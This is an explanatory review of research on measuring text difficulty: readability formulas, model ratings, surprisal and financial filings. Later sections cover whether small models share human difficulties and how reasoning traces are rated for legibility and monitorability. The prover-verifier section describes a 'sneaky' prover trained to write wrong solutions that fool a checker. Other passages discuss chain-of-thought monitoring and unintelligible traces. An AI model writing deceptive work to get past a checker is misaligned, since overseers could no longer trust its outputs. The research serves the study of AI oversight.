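| Fog index | 0.21 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (weakest of five models) | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (strongest of five models) | 0.56 |

Flesch-Kincaid was the most popular measure in the research on plain-language summaries that Cachola and colleagues surveyed. Readability formulas like this can fail because they penalize long words and don't account for explanations of them. In one of their examples, a summary used the term "acute respiratory distress syndrome" and explained it as "a very serious lung disease". People rated the summary 4.05 out of 5, but most of the formulas put it at college level or above.

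The size of the gap between 0.37 and 0.56 is uncertain because the 60 summaries cover only ten papers, and the model scores come from the best of three prompts, which Cachola and colleagues chose using the same summaries. But all five models beat all eight formulas, so the finding that models do better is more reliable than the size of the gap.

*Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 measures on five collections of English texts using Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree and is usually smaller than an ordinary correlation. Ratings from Llama 3.3 70B had absolute tau values between 0.43 and 0.73, depending on the collection and the prompt. Across the collections, the ratings from its three prompts had average ranks between 2.4 and 3.2. The best measure that didn't use a model, a count of difficult words, had an average rank of 8.6.

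A simple count sometimes did as well as a sophisticated score. For explanations written by GPT-4, word count agreed with people's ratings at 0.46 and the Automated Readability Index at 0.36. GPT-4 had written longer explanations for more advanced readers, so a measure could do well just by detecting length. A trained model meant to rate readability had close to zero agreement with people's ratings of the same texts, possibly because nearly all the texts were clear and grammatical and it put them in the same class.

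Grossman and Chen's study has the broadest coverage, with ten open models and 14 collections in six languages. They found that simply asking for a rating, as Trott and Rivière did, beat the best formula on only six of the 14. They made two changes. Where human raters had worked from a written scale, they put its definitions in the prompt. They also replaced the model's single answer with an average weighted by probability:

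$$s = \sum_v v \cdot p(v)$$

Here $p(v)$ is the model's probability for the rating $v$. If the probabilities are 0.6 for a rating of 4 and 0.4 for a rating of 5, the score is 4.4 instead of 4. With both changes, their prompts beat the older method on 13 of the 14 collections. They then combined this score with a readability formula's score, giving the model's score more weight when its reported confidence was higher. The table shows four of the English collections and the average for all 14.

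| Collection | Best formula | Surprisal-based score | Simple model rating | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Cambridge, texts for language learners | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| MedReadMe, medical sentences | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| OneStop, news articles at three levels | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Average of all 14 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

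The averages for the first three methods are almost identical, so which one looks best can easily depend on the choice of texts. The averages also mix correlations with accuracies, because three of the collections only record which of two texts is easier. Grossman and Chen chose the best formula for each collection after seeing the results. This inflates the results for both the formulas and the combined method, because someone scoring new documents wouldn't know which formula to choose.

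These studies provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated studies would. Three use CLEAR, and the scientific summaries in the studies by Belem and colleagues and by Cachola and colleagues come from the same earlier project.

### Why the verdicts differ

The eye-tracking study and the rating studies seem to disagree about language models because they test them on different things. Most of the rating studies compare texts on different subjects, and people take the subject into account when they judge difficulty. Belem and colleagues examined the reasons people gave for 90 of their ratings. Terminology was the most common reason, but people also mentioned analogies, and often called a text advanced because its topic belonged to a later stage of education. A model can match such ratings by classifying endergonic reactions as a university topic. The topic doesn't help when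 the comparison is between two versions of the same paragraph.

The models' scores may also have been too coarse for the eye-tracking test. A model that has to answer with a whole school grade will often give the original and simplified paragraphs the same grade, so the difference is zero. Grossman and Chen's results suggest the same. The simple model rating did worse than the best formula on all four of their collections that contain different versions of the same material. Weighting the answers by probability raised the rating's score by between 0.06 and 0.23, so that it beat the formula on three collections and nearly matched it on the fourth.

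Gruteke Klein and colleagues also tried a scale from 1 to 100 and got similar results. But a long scale doesn't help if a model uses only a few points on it. In one of the collections Belem and colleagues tested, 81% of the ratings on such a scale took one of three values. Repeating the eye-tracking comparison with probability-weighted ratings would show how much of the models' weakness comes from rounding.

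Comprehension is a third standard, and the traditional formulas are based on it. Comprehension scores can miss differences that eye movements reveal. Gruteke Klein and colleagues cite several studies in which adult native speakers found one version of a text much easier to read but understood both about equally well. Readers can slow down at a hard sentence until they understand it, so the difficulty affects their reading time but not their answers. Under a tight time limit, the same difficulty would probably lower their accuracy.

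Extraction difficulty includes both time and accuracy, so none of the three standards is enough by itself. Surprisal is the best-supported guide to reading effort within a paragraph, and model ratings are the best-supported guide to how difficult people will say a text is. None of these rating studies tested whether people could find a stated fact in a long document. To test a score for that purpose, an experimenter would have to compare it with how well time-limited readers answer questions about key facts in versions of the same document that differ in organization as well as wording.

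### Company filings

American companies must file an annual report called a 10-K. These reports are long, and investors have to find the information in them that bears on the company's value. Many financial studies have used the Fog index to measure how difficult this is, and the American securities regulator has considered using the index to identify badly written filings.

Loughran and McDonald argued in *Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures* (2014) that the Fog index works badly on these documents, because most of the words it counts as complex are ordinary business terms, such as "company", "operations" and "management", that don't confuse investors. In the sentence "The company's management reviewed its operations", three of the six words have at least three syllables, so the Fog index is 0.4 × (6 + 50) = 22.4, which corresponds to a doctorate or more. Sentence length is a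 reasonable measure in principle, but it is hard to calculate accurately in financial documents.

They recommend a much cruder measure, the size of the computer file a company submits. After controlling for other company characteristics, they found that larger files were followed by more volatile share prices, larger errors in earnings forecasts, and more disagreement among analysts. They conclude that the regulator should worry less about style, which varies little between these reports, and more about length.

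File size is a plausible proxy for search time, because an investor has more to look through in a longer document. If the bank added 26 pages of general information to its 14-page document and kept the average sentence and word lengths the same, the readability scores would not change, but the file would almost triple in size.

But file size is no better than Fog at detecting that a fact has moved from the first page to the last. It also can't distinguish a long report about a complicated business from a padded report about a simple one. Loughran and McDonald think business complexity doesn't fully explain their result, but their evidence comes from how markets and analysts behaved, not from tests of what readers found. They don't expect the measure to work for news articles or press releases.

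Measuring bloat is a way to separate padding from content. A language model shortens the report while trying to keep its information, and bloat is the share of the text that disappears:

$$B = 1 - \frac{\text{length of the shortened report}}{\text{length of the original}}$$

If a model cuts 8,000 words to 2,000, $B$ is 0.75. This figure depends on the model and its instructions, and a summary that leaves out something important can raise it. An experimenter should therefore check that readers can still answer the questions about key facts from the short version. Bloat also doesn't measure other kinds of difficulty, so a dense report with no padding scores low however hard it is to read, as does one that spreads a necessary definition over five pages.

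*Cutting Through the Fog*, an MIT thesis (Berger, 2025), used detailed prompts to have a model rate filings and compared the ratings with established measures, including file size and Fog. The ratings correlated with several company characteristics, but they were no better than the older measures at predicting earnings persistence, which is how far a company's current profits carry over into later years.

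That result counts against the ratings as a forecasting tool more than as a measure of reading difficulty. Profits can fall because a customer leaves or a patent expires, even if the company writes clearly. A more direct test would be to give investors a filing and a time limit, ask them for particular facts, and check whether the model's ratings predict how many they find.

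## Do smaller models and people find the same texts hard?

A small model can stand in for the bank's customer only if the letters that are hard for it are also hard for her. Researchers have tested this by giving people and models the same worked solutions to maths problems, simplified news articles, exam questions and single sentences.

### Training a model to write for a small checker

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a large model (the prover) to write solutions to grade-school maths problems that a much smaller model (the verifier) could check. They then had people check the solutions under a time limit. Both models came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family.

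They call a prover checkable if it meets two conditions. Let $\pi(x)$ be the prover's solution to problem $x$, let $c$ be 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, and let $v$ be the verifier's verdict, from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept). Completeness means that the prover always solves the problem and the verifier always accepts the solution:

$$c(x,\pi(x)) = v(x,\pi(x)) = 1 \quad \text{for every } x$$

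Soundness means that no prover $\pi'$ of the same kind can get a wrong solution accepted:

$$c(x,\pi'(x)) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; v(x,\pi'(x)) = 0 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ and } \pi'$$

Real models never meet either condition perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues look for a verifier that accepts most correct solutions and rarely accepts wrong ones, even those that another model wrote to fool it.

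The training runs in rounds. First, the verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using equal numbers of each from earlier provers. Then reinforcement learning trains the prover, which gets one of two roles for each problem. In both roles it should write a solution that the verifier accepts, but the solution should be correct in the "helpful" role and wrong in the "sneaky" role. The next verifier trains on the new solutions, including the deceptive ones.

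Let $V'$ be the verifier's score for a solution, minus its average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem. The reward that worked best was

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution suits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it doesn't} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \leq 0 \end{cases}$$

A correct solution that doesn't convince the verifier therefore earns −1, the same as an unconvincing wrong one. The prover can't score well with a correct solution that the verifier can't follow.

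In the main human test, 75 contractors had 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct. They saw equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions from each stage of training, never learned whether they had judged correctly, and gave 15,983 usable judgments.

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover with a reward for correct answers alone. It became very accurate, but people became slower and less accurate at judging its solutions, especially on problems that it couldn't solve reliably. The solutions grew longer because the model solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible. Length alone may explain part of this decline, because a person reads about 180 words in 45 seconds at an average speed, while the verifier always processes the whole solution.

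With checkability training, people's accuracy and speed improved from round to round. By the end, they judged the helpful solutions about as well as those from the starting model, which had learned from human-written maths. This prover solved far more problems than the starting model but fewer than the prover trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax.

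Training against a small model kept the solutions checkable for people, which is good evidence that the two kinds of reader share some difficulties. But it isn't evidence that any small model would work as a test reader, because this verifier was trained on many solutions marked right or wrong. The main test also compared stages of training, so it can't show whether the particular solutions that misled the verifier also misled people.

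### The flawed pilot and the size of the verifier

The evidence on deceptive solutions comes from an earlier pilot, which Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. Ten contractors had a minute per solution and judged the rounds in order over a month. Their accuracy on deceptive solutions fell from round to round, which Kirchner and colleagues report as a finding in their abstract. But the fall could also be due to fatigue over the month. The contractors may have become more practiced too, but that would have raised their accuracy.

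Two other results about people come from the same pilot. In one, the prover was rewarded only for the verifier's score, with no assigned role and no check on correctness. People were no more accurate at judging its solutions in later rounds, although the verifiers became harder to fool. If that result is right, a verifier can improve without the solutions becoming easier for people to judge, but practice and fatigue could have hidden a change in either direction.

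Training worked in much the same way with verifiers whose own training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computation as the prover's. With a ten-thousandth, it became unstable and produced a weak prover. When asked how old a girl's father is, that prover wrote sentence after sentence about introducing "useful notations" and ended with an answer in dollars. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to follow, and the verifier didn't get better at resisting deception.

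Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very weak verifier can't check the work at all, and that a prover can too easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, though they say poorly chosen training settings could explain both failures. The main human test used only a verifier a thousandth of the prover's size, so the results for the other workable sizes show how training behaved but not how well people could check the prover's work.

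### Solving first and explaining afterwards

The legibility tax might arise because one model has to find the answer and explain it in the same text. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) splits these tasks between two models. A solver trains only for correctness, and a translator then rewrites its solution for the verifier without changing the answer.

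On 1,024 test problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the translated version got 56.9%. An ordinary prover-verifier game with the same small open models got only 22.3%. This gap probably overstates the benefit of splitting the work, because the ordinary prover could not reason before writing its solution. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its low accuracy.

The paper includes no human study. It reports that the translations generally became shorter and more structured, which is promising but doesn't show that people can check them. The solver was wrong on 43% of the problems, and the translator had to keep those wrong answers. A human study would need to test whether people catch more of the errors in the translations or are more easily convinced by the tidier presentation.

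### People and a model reading the same simplified articles

Agrawal and Carpuat (2023), in *Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?*, compared people and a model on something closer to the bank's letters. They took a set of 60 *Guardian* paragraphs with questions written by Berzak and colleagues, and prepared 11 versions of each paragraph: the original, an editor's simplification, and the outputs of nine automatic systems. A group of 112 native English speakers answered 180 questions about each version of the set. Besides the four usual options, readers could say that the passage didn't support any answer.

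| Version | Questions people answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Original | 78.3% |
| Editor's simplification | 77.2% |
| Best automatic system | 76.1% |
| ChatGPT | 74.4% |
| Second-worst automatic system | 67.8% |
| Worst automatic system (Keep it Simple) | 20.5% |

UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with three billion weights, then answered the same questions. The rank correlation between its ordering of the systems and people's was 0.838, or 0.744 without Keep it Simple, which any sensible measure would rank last. The correlation for the Flesch-Kincaid grade was only 0.126 with that system and 0.335 without it, so the model predicted people's ordering much better here than the readability formula did.

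But the model was poor at separating systems with similar scores. The human ranking of those systems is also uncertain, because each system's score comes from 180 answers and has a standard error of about three percentage points. Two systems four points apart would need roughly 900 answers each to make chance an unlikely explanation for the gap. Some of the disagreement between the model and people is therefore probably due to noise in the human scores.

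UnifiedQA also scored higher on the editor's simplifications than on the originals, whereas native speakers did about equally well on both. Using UnifiedQA to compare just those two versions would have suggested a benefit that native speakers didn't show. They might still have read the simplified version faster, but the study compared accuracy.

The 0.838 agreement is also limited as evidence about extraction difficulty, because the automatic systems differed largely in how much they deleted. Keep it Simple cut the average paragraph from 137 words to 74, and people marked about 64% of the questions about its output as unanswerable. The agreement therefore shows mainly that people and models detect the same missing information. It is weaker evidence that they find the same information hard to extract when nothing has been deleted.

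### Which questions are hard for whom

Test developers need to know how hard a question is before using it in an exam, so they try it on hundreds of students. If models failed the same questions as students, these trials could be much cheaper.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, tested 21 models on four sets of questions with known difficulty for real students: the American medical licensing exam, Cambridge English reading tests, and the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American college admission test. They compared the students' results with two kinds of estimate. For one, each model saw the question and its answer and predicted how hard students would find it. For the other, the models took the test themselves, and Li and colleagues worked out difficulty from their mistakes with the Rasch model, a standard tool in testing:

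$$P(\text{model } m \text{ answers question } i \text{ correctly}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_m - \beta_i)}}$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the ability of the model and $\beta_i$ is the difficulty of the question. When the two are equal, the chance of a correct answer is one half.

| Questions | Correlation of models' predictions with student difficulty (average) | Correlation of difficulty from models' mistakes with student difficulty | Hardest third for students that over 90% of models got right |
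|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing | 0.13 | 0.13 | 70.4% |
| Cambridge reading | 0.30 | 0.31 | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.29 | 0.30 | 25.5% |
| SAT maths | 0.41 | 0.39 | 32.2% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the models' mistakes are an even worse guide than their predictions. The mistakes are a worse guide than the best models' predictions, but the table's averages for mistakes and predictions are almost identical. They also found that the models' predictions agreed more with one another than with the students' results. The models therefore share much of their error, so averaging the predictions of several models removes only part of it.

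The medical questions show why the models' mistakes can be a poor guide to what students find hard. In the Rasch model, a question's estimated difficulty depends only on how many test-takers got it right. For 75.6% of the medical questions, at least 19 of the 21 language models answered correctly, so those questions share just three difficulty values. Because of this ceiling effect, the models' difficulty ranking has too many ties to match the students' closely.

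On the Cambridge reading questions, more capable models predicted difficulty better up to a point, which somewhat qualifies the study's claim that scale doesn't reliably help. The correlation between predicted and actual difficulty was 0.00 for Llama2-7B, 0.44 for Qwen2.5-32B and 0.49 for GPT-4.1, but 0.36 for the stronger GPT-5.

### Asking a strong model to read badly

When Li and colleagues told capable models to answer like weak students, the models' accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point.

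Balog and Bakken (2026) found the same in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, using 750 reading questions that 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 had answered. One half of the pupils averaged 68.7% and the other half 66.1%. Six models told to answer as a typical fifth-grader, who "may not always answer correctly", scored between 95.6% and 98.5%. Random guessing produced a spread of scores closer to the pupils' than any of the models did.

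Restricting what the model could use worked better than giving it instructions. The model first extracted a limited number of statements from the text, to imitate a child's working memory, and then answered from those statements alone. This narrowed the gap for several models. The bank customer has a similar problem, because a reader who can hold only a few statements in memory will forget the definition of Tier B before she reaches the Threshold.

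Role-play has done better in mathematics. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models play classrooms of students at four ability levels, and compared the share of correct answers with real students' results on 631 American test questions. The best correlations were 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 for grades 4, 8 and 12. Without playing a role, the models got between 56% and 93% of the questions right, so many of them already made a substantial number of mistakes.

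Acquaye and colleagues say that models weaker at maths, mainly Google's Gemma family, gave the best predictions. Their figures suggest that a model's family matters at least as much as its weakness at maths. Llama-3-8B was less accurate than Qwen2.5-32B (81% against 93%) but predicted eighth-graders' results less well (0.44 against 0.62). Gemma 3 27B was more accurate than Gemma 2 9B (83% against 72%) and also predicted better (0.72 against 0.61).

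Results can look better if the model is given data on student performance, as GPT-4o was in *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models for Estimating the Reading Comprehension Question Difficulty* (Jain, Hollander and colleagues, 2025). Its difficulty estimates partly matched those from 2,142 learners. Even with this data, its estimates bunched in the middle and missed the easiest and hardest questions.

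### Seven kinds of difficult sentence

*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) tested people and 31 models on sentences that psychologists know to be hard. Garden-path sentences, such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods," lead the reader into a wrong interpretation. Most people say yes when asked whether the man hunted the deer, although the sentence doesn't say so. Other types nest one clause inside another, pile up negatives, or contain two similar nouns that are easy to confuse.

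Each difficult sentence had a plainer version, such as "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted." People saw the sentence one word at a time, at two words per second, then had five seconds to answer. Each person answered only one real question, so practice couldn't affect the results. On the difficult sentences, their accuracy averaged 28.3%, ranging from 13.3% to 41.7% across the seven sentence types.

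Larger models ranked the seven types more like people did. The closest match was o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a rank correlation of 0.929. That is weaker evidence than it may seem, because if 31 models had ranked seven types at random, at least one would have matched people that well about one time in ten. The rise in correlation with model size in most model families is better evidence.

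In the comparison between difficult and plain sentences, by contrast, people did better on the plain version of every type, and so did models of middling strength. Very weak models did badly on both versions, and very strong ones did well on both. Amouyal and colleagues call the range of model strength in between the "sweet spot", and it depends on the type of sentence. For sentences with two similar nouns, most Qwen models with 14 billion weights or more were too strong to show the human pattern. For one kind of garden-path sentence, the Llama models needed at least 11 billion weights to show it.

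Whether models and people find the same texts hard matters when choosing a test reader to measure a text's extra difficulty. GPT-5 correctly answered 98% of the questions about doubly nested clauses, compared with 32.3% for people. A contract full of nested clauses might therefore be no harder for GPT-5 than a plainly written one and still be very hard for a tenant.

### Model size and reading times

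Surprisal, a measure of how unlikely a word is according to a language model, was better than most readability scores at predicting how easily people read a paragraph.

Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the reverse. They used reading times from 181 people who read ten stories and eye-movement records from ten people who read newspaper editorials. They first predicted the time spent on each word from simple features, such as its length and position. Then they added surprisal and measured how much the prediction improved:

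$$\Delta LL = LL_{\text{with surprisal}} - LL_{\text{without surprisal}}$$

$LL$ is the log-likelihood, which is higher when a statistical model makes the observed times more probable. In each of the three model families tested, the smallest model gave the largest improvement in $LL$ for both sets of readers. The fit got steadily worse as the models grew, over a range of sizes from 124 million to 66 billion weights.

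The larger models made most of their errors on nouns, adjectives and names, where they predicted shorter reading times than people needed. Suppose a story mentions a minor historical figure. A small model might give the surname a probability of 1/32 (a surprisal of 5 bits), while a large model whose training data included the name many times might give it 1/4 (2 bits). A reader who has never heard of the person slows down as the small model's surprisal predicts.

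*Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) separated the effect of model size from that of training. It used copies of eight models, saved during training on the same text in the same order. Most models predicted people's reading times best after about two billion tokens, when size made no consistent difference. By the end of training, at around 300 billion tokens, the larger models predicted reading times less well. Oh and Schuler also trained even smaller models, and the smallest of these did worse too, so a model needs some minimum capacity. A reader class is therefore defined partly by the amount of training text.

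### Why larger models can be both closer to people and further away

These results seem to conflict about whether more capable models resemble people more. But the studies compare different quantities.

| Study | What it compares | Unit | Effect of a more capable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amouyal and colleagues | Order of sentence types by accuracy | Average of many sentences | Closer to people |
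| Amouyal and colleagues | Whether a plain version is easier | Pair of versions | Closer, then further |
| Li and colleagues | Order of exam questions by difficulty | Single question | No reliable gain |
| Oh and Schuler | Surprisal and reading time | Single word | Further from people |

Averaging over sentences of the same type explains part of the difference. Suppose people answer 20%, 30% and 40% of questions correctly on three types of sentence, and a strong model answers 60%, 80% and 98%. The types rank in the same order for both, so a study of sentence types would report perfect agreement. But the model gets nearly every sentence of the third type right, so its answers can't show which of those sentences people find hardest, and a study of individual sentences would find little agreement.

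Surprisal can also keep changing after accuracy has reached its maximum. With further training, a model that already answers every question correctly can still get better at predicting the next word, so its predictions can become less like a person's while its answers stay the same.

Difficulty also depends on what the reader already knows. A medical question is hard for students who haven't learned the fact it tests, but easy for a model of any size that has learned it. Sentences about chefs and bankers don't require such knowledge, so more of their difficulty comes from the wording.

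### Seconds and tokens

Accuracy isn't the only way to compare effort. Reasoning models write more tokens on some questions than others, just as people take more seconds.

*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared people and reasoning models on questions that ask for the best explanation of some facts. Question length had a correlation of 0.669 with people's response times, so the study removed the effect of length. The relationship between GPT-OSS-120B's token counts and people's response times remained highly significant. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty when reasoning about content moderation dilemmas* (2025) looked for a similar relationship in decisions about online posts. It warns that a correlation doesn't show that people and models reach their answers in the same way.

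Models and people don't always find the same texts hard. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) used 50 items built from invented words. The model o4-mini wrote more tokens on the items that took people longer, but this pattern did not hold generally across models.

A token limit is also not equivalent to a time limit. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), changing the reasoning budget of two GPT-OSS models didn't change how closely their effort matched people's. The study also calls token counts a coarse measure of computation. An experimenter can reasonably use token counts to rank questions by effort after testing the model on similar material, but this evidence doesn't show how many tokens correspond to 45 seconds.

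### When a weaker model has tracked people

Smaller models and people agree most closely on difficulty when they are given very different versions of the same material and the results are averaged over many questions. The simplified articles and the maths solutions from different stages of training met these conditions. Keeping the subject constant helps, as in the eye-tracking comparison of paired paragraphs, and averaging removes much of the noise from single questions.

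The model also has to be neither too strong nor too weak for the material. The right strength varied even between types of sentence, so a model that worked for news articles may not work for contracts. The only direct way to find out is a small trial with people on the new kind of text.

Models and people have agreed poorly about difficulty when experimenters used the models to rank individual questions, to separate versions with nearly equal scores, or to judge material that the models knew from training. Telling a model to imitate a weaker reader hasn't fixed this for reading, but limiting what the model can retain has helped.

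The maths solutions, paragraphs and sentences in these experiments were short enough for people to look at all or most of the text, so none of the experiments involved searching through a long document. If a small model fails to connect the Maintenance Charge on page 2 with the Threshold on page 9, the customer may well find it hard too. But if the model succeeds, she could still miss the fee, because the model processed all fourteen pages and she may have stopped at the third.

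## What the measures report about text written by current AI models

Researchers have scored the reasoning traces and finished prose of AI models. Most of the scores come from other models or readability formulas rather than from people reading under a time limit.

### A 0-to-4 scale for reasoning traces

An autorater is a language model prompted to grade texts against a written scale. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at Google DeepMind. It gives each reasoning trace a score from 0 to 4 for legibility and another for coverage. Legibility here means the person who asked the question could follow the trace without help. Coverage means the trace contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the model's answer.

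The prompt includes graded examples, all about the hypotenuse of a right triangle with sides of 3 and 4:

| Trace | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Names the Pythagorean theorem and works through the arithmetic | 4 | 4 |
| Gives the same reasoning in German, though the question was in English | 0 | 4 |
| "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5." | 4 | 2 |
| Describes clouds shaped like the numbers and a bird singing about 5 | 2 | 2 |

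Emmons and colleagues grade only traces that led to correct answers on difficult tasks. On an easy task, the model might not need the written steps, so it could make up the trace after reaching its answer. Traces that end in wrong answers are often muddled, so grading them would make the score depend partly on the model's ability.

Neither score measures the reader's time. A trace can include several wrong approaches before the right one and still get full marks. If a chatbot took thirty pages to work out that the bank's customer owes £12 a month, its trace could score 4 on both scales. Emmons and colleagues think that burying the key step in irrelevant text might lower the scores indirectly, but they don't describe testing padding among the kinds of damage they tried.

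The researchers tested the autorater on several other kinds of damaged trace. They started with a chemistry problem and a trace that a person had judged perfect, then damaged the trace by hand and adjusted the prompt until the autorater's scores matched the ones they expected. Next they damaged real traces automatically. To lower legibility, they encoded the text, rewrote it in a fictional language, swapped words for nonsense, changed language every few words, or imitated the odd style of problematic traces from earlier research. Legibility scores fell from nearly 100% of the maximum to between 0 and 50%. To lower coverage, they deleted paragraphs, the most important step, or the whole trace. Coverage scores fell, while legibility scores often stayed high.

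These checks show that the autorater can detect severe damage. They don't show that a person would need longer with a trace scoring 3 than with one scoring 4, because they included no timed readers. The imitated style is the most realistic test, but it is also extreme. Model ratings of ordinary texts agreed fairly well with people's opinions but poorly with their eye movements, so an autorater could detect gibberish and still miss moderate differences in reading effort.

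### Scores near the ceiling

Emmons and colleagues then graded five models on tasks from four difficult benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond, ARC-AGI and AIME. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the main autorater and repeated the grading with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, in case Pro rated its own writing too highly.

| Model | Legibility (Pro) | Legibility (Flash) | Coverage (Pro) | Coverage (Flash) |
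|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 99.9% | 97.9% | 98.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.7% | 99.6% | 96.7% | 96.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 97.8% | 98.1% | 97.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.3% | 93.6% | 95.3% | 94.0% |

The models' legibility scores differ very little. GPT-OSS-120B scored 99.7%. If every imperfect trace lost just one point out of four, about one in 86 of its traces was imperfect, compared with about one in 31 for DeepSeek-R1. A researcher who wanted 100 imperfect GPT-OSS-120B traces to test on people would have to grade about 8,600.

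Switching autoraters changes the scores by more than most of the differences between models. By the same calculation, Pro took a point off one Qwen3 trace in nine, and Flash one in four. Both autoraters ranked the five models in the same order for legibility, which is somewhat reassuring. But both are Gemini models and ranked the two Gemini models highest, so their agreement could reflect a bias toward that family's style. An autorater from another developer would be a better check.

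No trace scored below 2 for legibility. When the autorater took points off, it described the text as repetitive, circular or convoluted, and noted that DeepSeek-R1 occasionally switched to Chinese. I take the scores as good evidence that these models, all from 2025, rarely wrote gibberish on these tasks, but as weak evidence about how long a person would need to follow the reasoning.

### GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1 in two studies

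Two of the five models also appear in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, which tested whether weaker models could finish a problem when given part of a trace. The last two rows of the table show F1 scores from the same study's test of weak models as checkers. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

| Measure | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility, autorater | 99.7% | 99.2% |
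| Coverage, autorater | 96.7% | 98.1% |
| First-order transfer utility | 11th of 12 | 3rd of 12 |
| Second-order transfer utility | 5th of 12 | 10th of 12 |
| Weak checker, planted errors in MATH | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Weak checker, natural errors in MATH | 0.47 | 0.85 |

GPT-OSS-120B does slightly better on legibility and much worse on first-order transfer utility. Both results can hold because a trace can consist of clear sentences and still skip steps. According to the autorater's comments, some of GPT-OSS-120B's traces left out the derivation behind the answer or never mentioned the final solution. GPT-OSS-120B also scores lower on coverage, which is meant to detect missing steps.

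The autorater could also miss some gaps because it is too capable. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that which steps a trace has to spell out depends implicitly on the autorater's ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro might fill in a missing line of algebra and give the trace full marks, while a model with one billion parameters would be unable to follow the trace past that gap.

The contrast is at most weak evidence, because two unrelated measures would rank two models in opposite orders half the time. The two studies also used different sets of tasks. Emmons and colleagues graded traces only from problems each model got right, so a model that solved harder problems contributed traces on harder problems. The transfer study is inconsistent about which problems it included.

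DeepSeek-R1 also writes far longer traces than GPT-OSS-120B, and longer traces scored higher on first-order transfer utility. The large gap in the last row is also partly due to difficulty, because each model made different natural errors. Planted errors control for this better, and with them the gap is only 0.07. To compare the measures properly, a researcher would give the same traces, on problems every model had solved, to the autorater, the weak readers and people with a time limit.

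### Traces that turn unintelligible

Some traces contain text that nobody can follow. A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours*, an online essay about reasoning traces, quotes the phrase "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" from OpenAI's model o3. The commenter doubts that o3 wrote this way for efficiency, since efficient writing wouldn't repeat a word several times in a row. They suspect that the style drifted because nothing in training rewarded ordinary language. Sullivan and Koller's proof allows for such drift. The quotation shows that it can happen, but not how often.

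In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Jose tried to measure how often chains of thought are hard to read. For DeepSeek-R1, the test used three traces for each of 100 GPQA Diamond questions, with the answer options removed. GPT-4o scored each trace for illegibility, with higher scores for text that was harder to read. The average was 4.30, and about a fifth of the traces scored 7 or more.

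DeepSeek-R1 is an open model, so many companies run it on their own computers and sell access. Jose's requests had all gone to one such company, Targon. The blogger nostalgebraist suspected a faulty setup there and repeated the test with another company, Novita, reporting the results in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*:

| | Targon (original) | Novita (repeat) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.31 | 2.28 |
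| Traces scoring 3 or more | 79.3% | 33% |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Wrong answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No trace from Novita scored above 5, and nostalgebraist found none that was illegible in any meaningful sense. If Targon had been running the model correctly and Novita had not, Targon's version should have answered more accurately, but it did not. Both companies seem to have used the same compressed number format, so the cause of the fault is unclear.

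Jose replied that the repeat was convincing and that some of the paper's claims therefore lacked good evidence. Jose added that the grader had also inflated the scores of some text that was legible but hard to follow. Jose thought the paper's results for Qwen models depended less on which company ran the models, but wasn't confident.

In the same data, illegible reasoning was no better than legible reasoning, and possibly worse, at leading the model to a correct answer. In the original run, 42 of the 60 most illegible traces ended in wrong answers, partly because the questions were harder. On the questions where Targon's traces averaged 7 or more, Novita's legible traces ended in wrong answers 48% of the time, compared with 29% overall. Targon's answers to those same questions were wrong 78% of the time, 30 percentage points more than Novita's.

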